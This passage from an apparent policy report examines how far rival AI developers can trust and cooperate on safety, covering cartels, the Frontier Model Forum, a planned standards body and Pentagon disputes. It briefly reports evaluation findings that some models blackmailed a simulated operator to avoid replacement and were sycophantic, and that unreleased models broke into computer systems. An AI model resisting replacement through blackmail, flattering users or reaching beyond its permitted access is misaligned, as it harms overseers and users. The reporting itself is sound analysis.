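Personal relationships seem to help cooperation between rivals last. In the citric acid cartel, senior executives known as "the masters" agreed on the broad terms, and lower-level managers known as "the sherpas" exchanged monthly sales figures. Levenstein and Suslow think that communication at several levels builds trust and makes an agreement more flexible. Social similarity can matter too. British shipping cartels were more likely to accept a new competitor, rather than start a price war against it, if its owners had high social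 status.

These examples support Kale and colleagues' emphasis on close interaction at several levels, but they don't show how much trust contributed, because the cartels with the best relationships also tended to have good information about their members. For AI developers, regular meetings may be most useful for revising an agreement when a new kind of model makes it obsolete.

### Would an accident at one AI developer hurt the others?

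A serious accident at one AI developer would probably lead to public anger and stricter laws for all of them. How much it hurt the other developers would depend on whether people distinguished between the companies. After Bhopal, most Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies. But someone who stops trusting one chatbot can switch to another in minutes, so a careful developer might gain customers from a rival's accident.

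A shared loss is also not enough to make every company careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the whole industry often bears the loss when self-regulation fails. Suppose an accident at any of five developers would make each of them lose 100. One developer can save 5 a year by skimping on tests, which raises the chance of an accident that year by 2 percentage points. Its own expected loss rises by 2, so it gains 3 overall, while the combined expected loss of the other four rises by 8. The other four have good reason to check on it, but it has no reason to test properly unless they can detect and punish skimping.

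Fear of a shared loss can also lead companies to lobby against regulation instead of improving safety. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for the oil industry and was also its main lobbyist. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the standards had increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". Regulators had adopted many of these standards as law. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. The commission blamed differences in regulation and safety culture. An AI industry body that set standards and lobbied for its members would face the same conflict of interest.

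### Could AI developers see each other cheat?

King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because the law made factories report their emissions in pounds. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Accident counts are a poor substitute, since a careless developer may go years without a serious one.

An agreement with no measure of results tends to specify procedures instead. The first deadlines under the White House accord are procedural, so a developer can meet them even if its models become no safer. Responsible Care had the same weakness for at least its first decade.

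Inspections would reveal more, but the nuclear industry's approach would be hard to copy. An engineer who visited another utility's reactor was unlikely to learn anything that would win customers, but someone who examined a rival's unreleased AI model might. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. An independent body could inspect every developer and tell each one only whether the others had passed. Developers could also use an intermediary like Fides to compare incident figures without revealing whose they were, if competition law permits it.

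Even so, some promises would be easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can check whether a developer ran the tests it agreed to run, but it is much harder to discover that a developer found a new kind of attack and told nobody.

### Could anyone punish an AI developer?

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out that oil companies, like nuclear operators, need the government's permission to operate. Nuclear operators took their institute's criticism seriously partly because a regulator could close a plant. The September accord gives nobody similar power over AI developers. A standards authority modelled on the American brokers' self-regulator could expel a member, but expulsion would do a developer little harm unless customers, insurers or the government responded to it.

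Developers can punish a rival that withholds warnings by no longer sharing their own with it. This punishment is credible because it saves them effort and hurts mainly the rival. The same punishment would be far too weak to enforce a joint slowdown. If one developer secretly sped up, the others would naturally speed up too, which is the outcome the agreement was meant to prevent.

Compensation might work better, as it did in cartels. A developer that released a model too early might have to delay its next one, or give its rivals the safety research it had done in the meantime. Developers would need to agree on these rules in advance, because a company that has just gained a lead has little reason to give it up.

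The nuclear operators also had little reason to worry that newcomers would ignore their rules, because hardly anyone in the United States started work on a new reactor for about three decades after the accident. A slowdown by the five American AI developers would be exposed to competition from Chinese developers and from any new company with enough money to train a frontier model. It would last five to eight years if it matched the average cartel, but outside competition and rapid growth both suggest it would end sooner.

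## Do AI developers have the shared culture and personal ties the theory calls for?

Regional economists would expect AI developers to find cooperation easier than most rivals do. Capello and Faggian trace relational capital to a sense of belonging and cultural similarity, so two firms can have some of it before they make a deal. Anthropic and OpenAI are both headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are within an hour's drive. Their researchers move between the companies, write papers together and sign many of the same letters, but their chief executives sometimes insult each other in public.

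### What closeness did for firms in Italy and California

In their study of Italian firms, Capello and Faggian used two signs of belonging: hiring from other local firms, and how highly managers rated the contribution of local suppliers and customers to new products. They left out spin-offs because these were too rare. They measured innovation as the share of a firm's sales that came from new products.

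Both signs were associated with more innovation. Among 148 firms, size and research spending accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in innovation, and adding the two signs raised this to 28 per cent. In Piacenza both signs mattered, but in Milan only hiring did.

These results are better evidence that knowledge spreads than that firms trust each other, because staff also move between hostile employers. Innovative firms may simply attract their neighbours' staff. Also, suppliers and customers are not rivals.

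*Inside-Out* (Saxenian, 1996) offers evidence from closer to the AI industry, comparing Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Silicon Valley's companies competed intensely but also learned from each other through informal conversation and an open labour market. Companies around Boston kept more secrets and expected more loyalty. The two areas had about the same number of technology jobs in 1975, but by 1990 Silicon Valley's firms had added some 150,000, three times as many as Route 128's.

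Some of this difference may be due to law rather than culture. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California, but about as often as in other Californian clusters. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, which bar employees from leaving for a rival. AI researchers in the state can therefore move easily between rival developers whether or not those developers are on good terms.

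Saxenian's companies exchanged know-how, but they did not have to keep an agreement with a rival that both would hold back a product. Her evidence supports the prediction that AI developers will share useful information. It has much less bearing on whether they would keep a promise that cost them sales.

### Former colleagues

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks.

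Anthropic and OpenAI therefore began with many personal connections but little trust. According to former employees, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Working together can build knowledge-based trust, but it had made these founders suspicious of OpenAI's leaders.

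People have kept moving between the companies. In one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). In November, Cat Wu, who had led product for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, joined OpenAI. She was one of three leading people the Claude Code team lost within two weeks, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

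Each move gives a company someone who can call a former colleague at a rival, as the steel engineers did. But Shazeer, Jumper and Wu are known for building AI systems and products, so their old employers have reason to worry about what they know. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that bidding for the most sought-after researchers pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. A company that has just lost a researcher this way may not want to share more with the rival that hired them. Moves by safety researchers would be better evidence of ties that help companies cooperate on safety.

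### What researchers have signed together

The clearest sign of a shared research culture is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). It describes a "new and fragile opportunity" to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Of the 41 authors, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. The OpenAI authors included Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, two of the company's most senior scientists.

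A year later, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the American government support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The signers included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Such knowledge can be valuable in an assurance game, where each firm will cooperate only if it expects the others to. But neither document committed an employer to anything, and signing required little of the companies.

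Employees gave a rival more direct help in March 2026, when Anthropic sued the American government for labelling it a "supply-chain risk". More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity. They warned that the label would harm the whole American AI industry, so they were defending an interest their own employers shared.

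### The Pentagon contracts

The lawsuit arose from a dispute in which one developer could gain at another's expense. Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to ban using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted that the contract allow "all lawful use". On 27 February, Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the same limits as Anthropic.

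Employees of Google and OpenAI had meanwhile published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". The Decoder counted nearly 50 signers from OpenAI and 175 from Google, and the total later grew to nearly 900. According to the letter, which Reece (2026) quotes, the Pentagon was trying to make each company afraid that its rival would yield first. The signers thought this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

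The companies knew roughly where the others stood, but that was not enough for them to cooperate. Within hours of Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon collapsing, OpenAI made its own deal. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and described Altman's public statements as "straight up lies". Altman said it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power. He later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

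xAI also accepted the Pentagon's terms, and then Google did, although close to 600 of its employees had signed a letter against the deal. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, notes that Google could point out that its competitors had already agreed. Each company that accepted made it easier for the next to do the same.

OpenAI took the business while Anthropic was in trouble for holding a position that OpenAI said it shared. That is close to the opposite of what trust between firms would look like. There is no sign that OpenAI broke a promise to Anthropic, and it may have believed that its contract protected the limits both companies wanted. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought the contract seemed to include some guarantee against mass surveillance, which Google's did not.

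### Leaders at odds

In November 2026 the leaders disagreed over whether people should ever hand decisions to AI far more intelligent than themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over such decisions, and in many cases should. Neither Meta's Alexandr Wang nor Altman named Anthropic, but Wang wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to keep agency over the future.

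Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but thought it should have more independence in some tasks, such as driving cars. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*).

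It's hard to know how much of this was sincere. If the executives were mainly competing for public approval, the quarrel may not have affected what their security teams told each other. If they meant what they said, they disagree about what safety work should achieve, which would make common standards harder to write. Either way, their statements show little of the mutual respect that Kale and colleagues include in relational capital. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body that same autumn, probably more out of shared interests than friendship.

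The companies have also disagreed over politics, sometimes with their own staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Curi reports that officials in Washington find the companies inconsistent because they sometimes oppose regulation and sometimes support it. This inconsistency also makes it hard for a rival to predict what OpenAI will support next year.

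Anthropic has also lost support outside the industry. On 18 November, the day before its shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement against it, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of weakening its safety pledges while racing to build AI that improves itself. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the number of signers above 1,000.

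The statement is weak evidence of hostility between developers, because its prominent signers are mostly academics, campaigners and people at other kinds of company. But it shows how quickly a research community can split. Geoffrey Irving, who signed it, and Dan Hendrycks, whose centre led it, had co-written the monitoring paper with five Anthropic researchers only 16 months earlier.

### Can researchers hold their employers to a promise?

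Researchers can influence a company if replacing them is expensive. In the earlier example, where three small changes led a firm to break its promise, the firm gained 24 by cheating and lost future cooperation worth 20.3. If cheating also made researchers resign, and replacing them cost 5, the firm would lose 25.3 in total and would do better to keep its promise. Ties between researchers could strengthen the threat of resignation, because people who know each other find out sooner when an employer has cheated and have other places to work.

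Curi provides some support for this. OpenAI researchers and employees say they pushed the company to work more closely with state lawmakers, and it recently backed an auditing bill in California at the last minute. An investor in OpenAI said AI companies must take safety and regulation seriously to keep their best researchers. But a company spokesperson attributed its policies to the pace of the technology, and executives were also responding to a public backlash, so the researchers may have pushed in a direction the company was already going.

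Google's experience shows how the threat can weaken. In 2018 employee protests helped persuade the company not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but protests in 2026 did not stop the new contract. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Layoffs had weakened them further. By May almost every large American developer had accepted similar terms, so a researcher who objected had few places to go except Anthropic.

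A shared scientific opinion is also weaker than a promise. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites a Fortune report from September 2026 in which safety experts warned that the new design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future AI agents harder to monitor. If they were right, OpenAI put at risk the opportunity described in the paper that Pachocki and Chen had co-signed. The two may have judged the risk acceptable, and the paper did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

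Stock market investors add another pressure. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public, and its market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to nearer $1 trillion within days. Its new shareholders have no personal ties to people at OpenAI. Employees who own shares also lose money if keeping a promise to a rival lowers the price, so the people with the closest ties may have mixed feelings about keeping such promises. Nolan also reports that Anthropic, which now has over 5,000 employees, has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture.

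Dissent can also be risky. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues publicly endorsed his concerns while remaining at the company. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. A researcher who warns a friend at a rival company about a danger could face the same accusation. Ties between researchers are therefore most useful when their employers have agreed in advance what the researchers may tell each other, as some developers have done for certain threats.

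### Who is outside the circle?

The names on the two joint documents give a rough picture of which companies' researchers belong to the same circle.

| Developer | Authors on Korbak and colleagues' paper (of 41) | First 20 signers displayed on *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 11 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 4, including one at its foundation |
| Anthropic | 5 | 8 |
| Meta | 1 | 3 |
| Musk's AI business | 0 | 0 |
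| Chinese developers | 0 | 0 |

The 20 signers are a small, prominent sample, so other companies may have staff further down the list. The table also gives senior people the same weight as anyone else, although they can influence their employer more.

Meta is loosely connected to this circle. The 2025 paper has only one author from Meta, which suggests weak ties to the other companies' safety researchers. But Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, signed the 2026 statement, and the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

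Musk's company appears in neither column and is not a member of the Forum, but Fortune carried a report in May 2026 that Anthropic, a competitor, was renting Musk's data centre. Both companies would have something to lose if they fell out, so the lease could support some cooperation without any shared culture. It could also create friction, because a landlord that is also a rival can threaten to end the lease.

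Chinese developers share less culture and fewer personal ties with American researchers than those researchers share with each other. Cultural differences need not prevent cooperation, as Park and Ungson found for joint ventures. Lack of contact is probably the greater obstacle to relational capital. The American researchers' closeness could even make things worse if it leads them to treat a slowdown among friends as if it covered every developer.

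### Do similar people miss the same dangers?

Uzzi's point that closed circles stop hearing from outsiders may also apply to AI safety researchers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of handing control to AI is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", which he calls the "silent consensus". If he is right, safety researchers at several companies could share a controversial assumption for years without having to defend it to each other. Outsiders noticed it quickly, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, objected that God had given humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents".

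Capello and Faggian's results for Milan also suggest that variety is useful. Firms there that hired from local companies in other industries were more innovative, but hiring from their own industry had no detectable association with innovation. With only 59 firms, chance could explain this difference, and in Piacenza both kinds of hiring were associated with innovation.

Saxenian describes a company that suffered because its managers' backgrounds were too similar. Apollo Computer, near Boston, pioneered the engineering workstation in 1980 with a management team that had moved together from an older firm, Prime Computer. Apollo followed the habits of the region's established manufacturers and built a machine that was incompatible with others. Sun Microsystems, a Silicon Valley start-up whose founders were all in their twenties, used the widely available Unix operating system, published its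 specifications, and overtook Apollo in 1987. Anthropic's founders also came from one company, although Anthropic has since hired thousands of people from elsewhere.

The best reply is that a common language helps warnings spread faster. The monitoring paper appeared in July 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the same subject within about six months. When experts raised concerns about Astra in September 2026, researchers at every major American developer could understand the stakes without a long explanation. Engineers without a common language might lose weeks agreeing on basic terms first.

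A common language helps developers most with dangers that already have a name. To help identify other dangers, developers could invite people from outside AI, such as fraud investigators or hospital administrators, to their safety meetings. The meetings would be slower because these guests would need more explanation, but the guests would have less reason to assume that a risk was unimportant because nobody in the room had mentioned it before.

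## What do AI developers already share for safety, and what holds it in place?

Since March 2025, six American technology companies have let their staff warn one another across companies about certain attacks on AI models. Developers have also tested each other's models, opened a restricted model to outside defenders, and begun planning a body to set common standards.

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

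OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum had a mandate from the start to build channels for exchanging safety information, but its members took 20 months to sign an information-sharing agreement. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out with the members' experts and lawyers what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed.

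The Forum first tried something easier, which was to spread material that companies were already publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies heard about them. Anthropic and OpenAI gave up almost nothing by this. It also let the researchers get to know each other before anyone had to reveal a secret, which is how knowledge-based trust would normally begin.

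The 2025 agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Only members receive the information. Sharing is voluntary, so a member that kept quiet would presumably break no rule. Each warning is therefore a favour, and recipients learn something about the sender's goodwill. Formal rules protect members' confidentiality and intellectual property. This combination is close to the arrangement that Malhotra and Murnighan's experiments support, in which partners have a contract but still have chances to show good faith.

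The Frontier Model Forum reports that by February 2026 its members had used the exchange to jointly develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", which are requests that could come from either a legitimate scientist or an attacker. The Forum also planned to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. Musk's AI business would be an obvious candidate.

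Membership gives companies some reason to expect to keep dealing with each other. According to a copy of the Forum's membership rules on Longterm Wiki, a company commits to fund the Forum and take part in its activities for at least three years. The rules also require members to have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a model's release. A three-year commitment helps a self-enforcing agreement only if the companies expect to renew it, because a known end date would remove the reason to cooperate in the final year. All four founders are still members, and they completed their first term in July 2026 if the rule applied from the beginning.

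In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". This is when a company sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, against the rival's terms of service. All three developers lose if a Chinese competitor copies their models. A list of suspicious accounts is worth about as much to OpenAI even if Google has it too, so in von Hippel's model the extra value of exclusive possession is close to zero. Self-interest is enough to explain this exchange, which protects the companies' sales at least as much as it protects the public.

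Bloomberg's report appeared only weeks after Amodei accused Altman of lying about OpenAI's Pentagon contract, yet their companies kept exchanging information about a common threat. Perhaps the security teams had working relationships that the quarrel did not affect, or perhaps the exchange was too useful to give up.

Outsiders can't tell which, because little about the exchange is public. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found "very few public details" about how it worked. The Frontier Model Forum lists three updates on the subject between March 2025 and May 2026. None of them gives the number of warnings, describes a particular case or identifies which members contribute most. The Forum says the information helped its members make their models safer, but it has an interest in saying so.

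### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's models, looking for signs that a model would deceive people, resist control or help with something harmful. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests. Both published their results on 27 August as *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

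OpenAI reported that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of hard factual questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and gave more false answers. Which behaviour is safer depends on the use, since a model that rarely answers is of little help.

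Anthropic found that o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models in most of its tests. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 because they were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning it agreed with users too easily. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being replaced when the scenario gave them a strong reason and an easy opportunity.

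Anthropic published evidence that a rival's model had done better than its own, and OpenAI admitted a weakness in its reasoning models. Fairness was probably also in their interest, because each held unflattering results about the other and could expect a slanted report in return if it published one. The results are a poor basis for ranking the models, because the companies used different tests and each knew its own models better than the other's.

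The exercise also carried limited commercial risk. All six models were already on sale, so a tester could learn only a little more than a paying customer could. Neither company had to show the other an unreleased model or explain how it trained its models. Felstead cites the exercise as an example of direct cooperation between developers, and argues that such relationships allow a more hands-on exchange of expertise than an intermediary like the Forum does. That is plausible, but the companies gave each other far less access than would have put real secrets at risk.

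Before the exercise became public, the companies disagreed over another use of Claude. WIRED reported on 1 August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, in breach of its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models to measure progress and improve safety was normal in the industry, and that it was disappointed because Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's models.

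Anthropic said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. But those uses can be hard to distinguish from product development. An engineer who measures how well Claude writes code may be checking whether it would write a dangerous program, or setting a target for the next GPT model to beat. This is the problem of clarity that Gibbons and Henderson describe, in which companies disagree about what counts as cheating.

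OpenAI and Anthropic still published their joint exercise after the dispute. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the two matters were unrelated, and the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. Relational capital consists of ties like these between researchers. But the testing was over by the time of the dispute. Publishing a finished report takes much less trust than opening a model to a competitor again, so the episode is only modest evidence that the relationship was strong.

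### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general sale because of the model's skill at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Anthropic's announcement, the first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model.

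Google competes directly with Anthropic, yet it got early access to one of Anthropic's most powerful models. It also runs software that billions of people rely on, so excluding it would have left many of them exposed. The two companies have other reasons to stay on good terms, since Google invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. OpenAI was not among the first partners, and offered its own models to vetted defenders through a separate programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

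A partner could have abused its access to Mythos by collecting the model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic did not have to rely on goodwill to prevent this, because its partners used Mythos as a service, under contract, and Anthropic could withdraw access from any that broke the rules. Gulati would call this deterrence-based trust. It is easier to sustain than the trust a developer needs when it shares a jailbreak with a rival, because the developer can't take the jailbreak back.

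The partners' early access also gave defenders only a brief head start, of about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and concluded that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

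Anthropic bore most of the cost of Glasswing by delaying sales, and did not require its rivals to delay their own models. It could act alone because temporarily restricting one model brings some benefit even if no other developer does the same. Glasswing is therefore a useful safety measure but weak evidence about trust between rivals.

By the summer, the danger came from AI models themselves as well as from attackers misusing them. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that OpenAI and more than 130 other companies called for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats, after unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic had unexpectedly broken into sensitive computer systems over the internet. Signing such a statement requires very little of a company. The break-ins mattered more because both developers now shared a recent embarrassment,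 and everyone else had a reason to ask who was checking their work.

### A standards authority without a regulator behind it

The plan for a standards body began as a proposal with a role for the American government. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, on 14 July 2026. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) also traces the plan to his proposal. By mid-September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. He told reporters that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, though others have doubts about the competition law.

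The White House had considered a joint public and private body and drafted an executive order. 李 (2026), summarising The Information's account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the idea and the order stalled. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. Stan adds that the order had too little support inside the administration.

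The three companies' first choice was federal oversight, which they would have had less reason to want if they had trusted each other to keep their promises. They may also have wanted the government to bind competitors who would not join voluntarily, or to give them political cover. Any of these motives would fit the theory better than the idea that their goodwill toward each other was enough.

Under the September plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary pledges into specific practices and certify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members thought the center lacked the resources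 to do enough.

FINRA, the model for all this, has far more legal power than the term "self-regulator" suggests. In 1938, Congress amended the law on securities trading to let brokers' associations police their members under government supervision. Brokers formed an association under that law, and FINRA succeeded it in 2007. Brokerage firms that deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, which can demand their records and fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's market regulator, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

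Expulsion from FINRA usually puts a broker out of business. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the firm might close before it could win an appeal. The case shows how much power the law gives to a body that private firms fund and run.

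Suppose a broker earns 50 a year and could gain 20 by cheating. At the δ of 0.9 used in earlier examples, expulsion would cost it future earnings worth 450 today, so even a small chance of getting caught should deter it. Now suppose an AI developer could also gain 20 by skimping on tests, and membership of the standards authority is worth 1 a year to it in reputation. Expulsion would cost it only 9, because it could go on selling its models. The developer would therefore gain from cheating even if it were certain to be expelled.

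Nothing in the reported plan requires customers or the government to avoid companies outside the authority, and Stan notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. Without such backing, the authority would be in much the same position as Responsible Care.

Membership is just as uncertain. According to 李, the working group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, but could add them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would define which models count as frontier. Some people in the industry fear that it will use this power to keep competitors out, especially open-source developers who have no say in writing the rules. A careful developer might also want to exclude a rival that would weaken the rules, and outsiders would find it hard to tell these motives apart.

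The choice of leaders could ease that suspicion or make it worse. The working group had discussed several people from outside the three companies, including Arati Prabhakar, a science adviser to President Biden, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. It considered Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as scientific advisers. Some of the people on the list had not heard from the group. 金融界 reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, who was an AI adviser in the Trump White House until June, about becoming chief executive. Barnes would come closest to the "informed outsiders" whom King and Lenox recommend. Christiano's board seat would raise questions about OpenAI's influence.

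These late-September accounts are still the most detailed public description of the plan. Even if the authority opens on schedule, it will have to recruit members and certify auditors. The White House accord has moved faster, and some of its signers may choose their auditors before anyone is ready to certify them.

The accord shares the plan's main weakness. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed the deadlines. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The White House can at least put pressure on a company in other ways, as when the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a private authority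 would have no comparable threat.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) lists Hassabis, Huang, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and people from Anthropic among the guests. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, then ran confidential talks for about two months. It published the resulting ten principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace.

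The Dumfries House Principles on AI call for AI that serves people and the environment, prudence at the frontier, and human accountability. Under the principles, developers should make models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that stay under human control. According to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the aim was to set out human values and limits against which people could judge their choices, not to design a system of regulation.

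It isn't clear who has promised what under the principles, so a company that breaks them can hardly lose its reputation for keeping its word. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. The Ditchley Foundation refers more loosely to participants who contributed to them, and Faisal says the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

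The wording also makes a breach hard to identify. If a developer releases a model after two weeks of tests and a rival thinks it needed six, both can say they were prudent. The companies could agree to the principles without resolving any of their disagreements about testing or the speed of development, which may be why such different organisations agreed within three months.

The talks might have done more for relational capital than the text did. Senior people from rival companies spent time together in private, with a host who had no stake in the market. The King said they had shown "a remarkable willingness to listen" despite disagreement, though he was speaking as a gracious host. Kale and colleagues trace trust to close interaction, but they mean repeated contact between people who work together. A few meetings between executives would be a start at most. The King's influence also depends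 on companies wanting to accept his invitations, which they may do for the publicity.

The principles are too recent for any company to have tested them. If a developer cited them to explain a costly decision, such as postponing a profitable release, that would be an early sign of their influence.

### Do developers cooperate most where it costs least?

The table compares what a participant could gain by abusing each arrangement. The last two columns are judgements based on the public evidence.

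| Arrangement | What developers provide | What a participant could gain by abusing it | What mainly holds it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange, since March 2025 | Warnings about attacks and dangerous capabilities | Little from attack warnings, more from news about capabilities | Shared interest and an agreement that protects secrets |
| OpenAI and Anthropic tests, 2025 | Access to released models with some safeguards relaxed | Some knowledge of a rival's weaknesses | Each company held results about the other |
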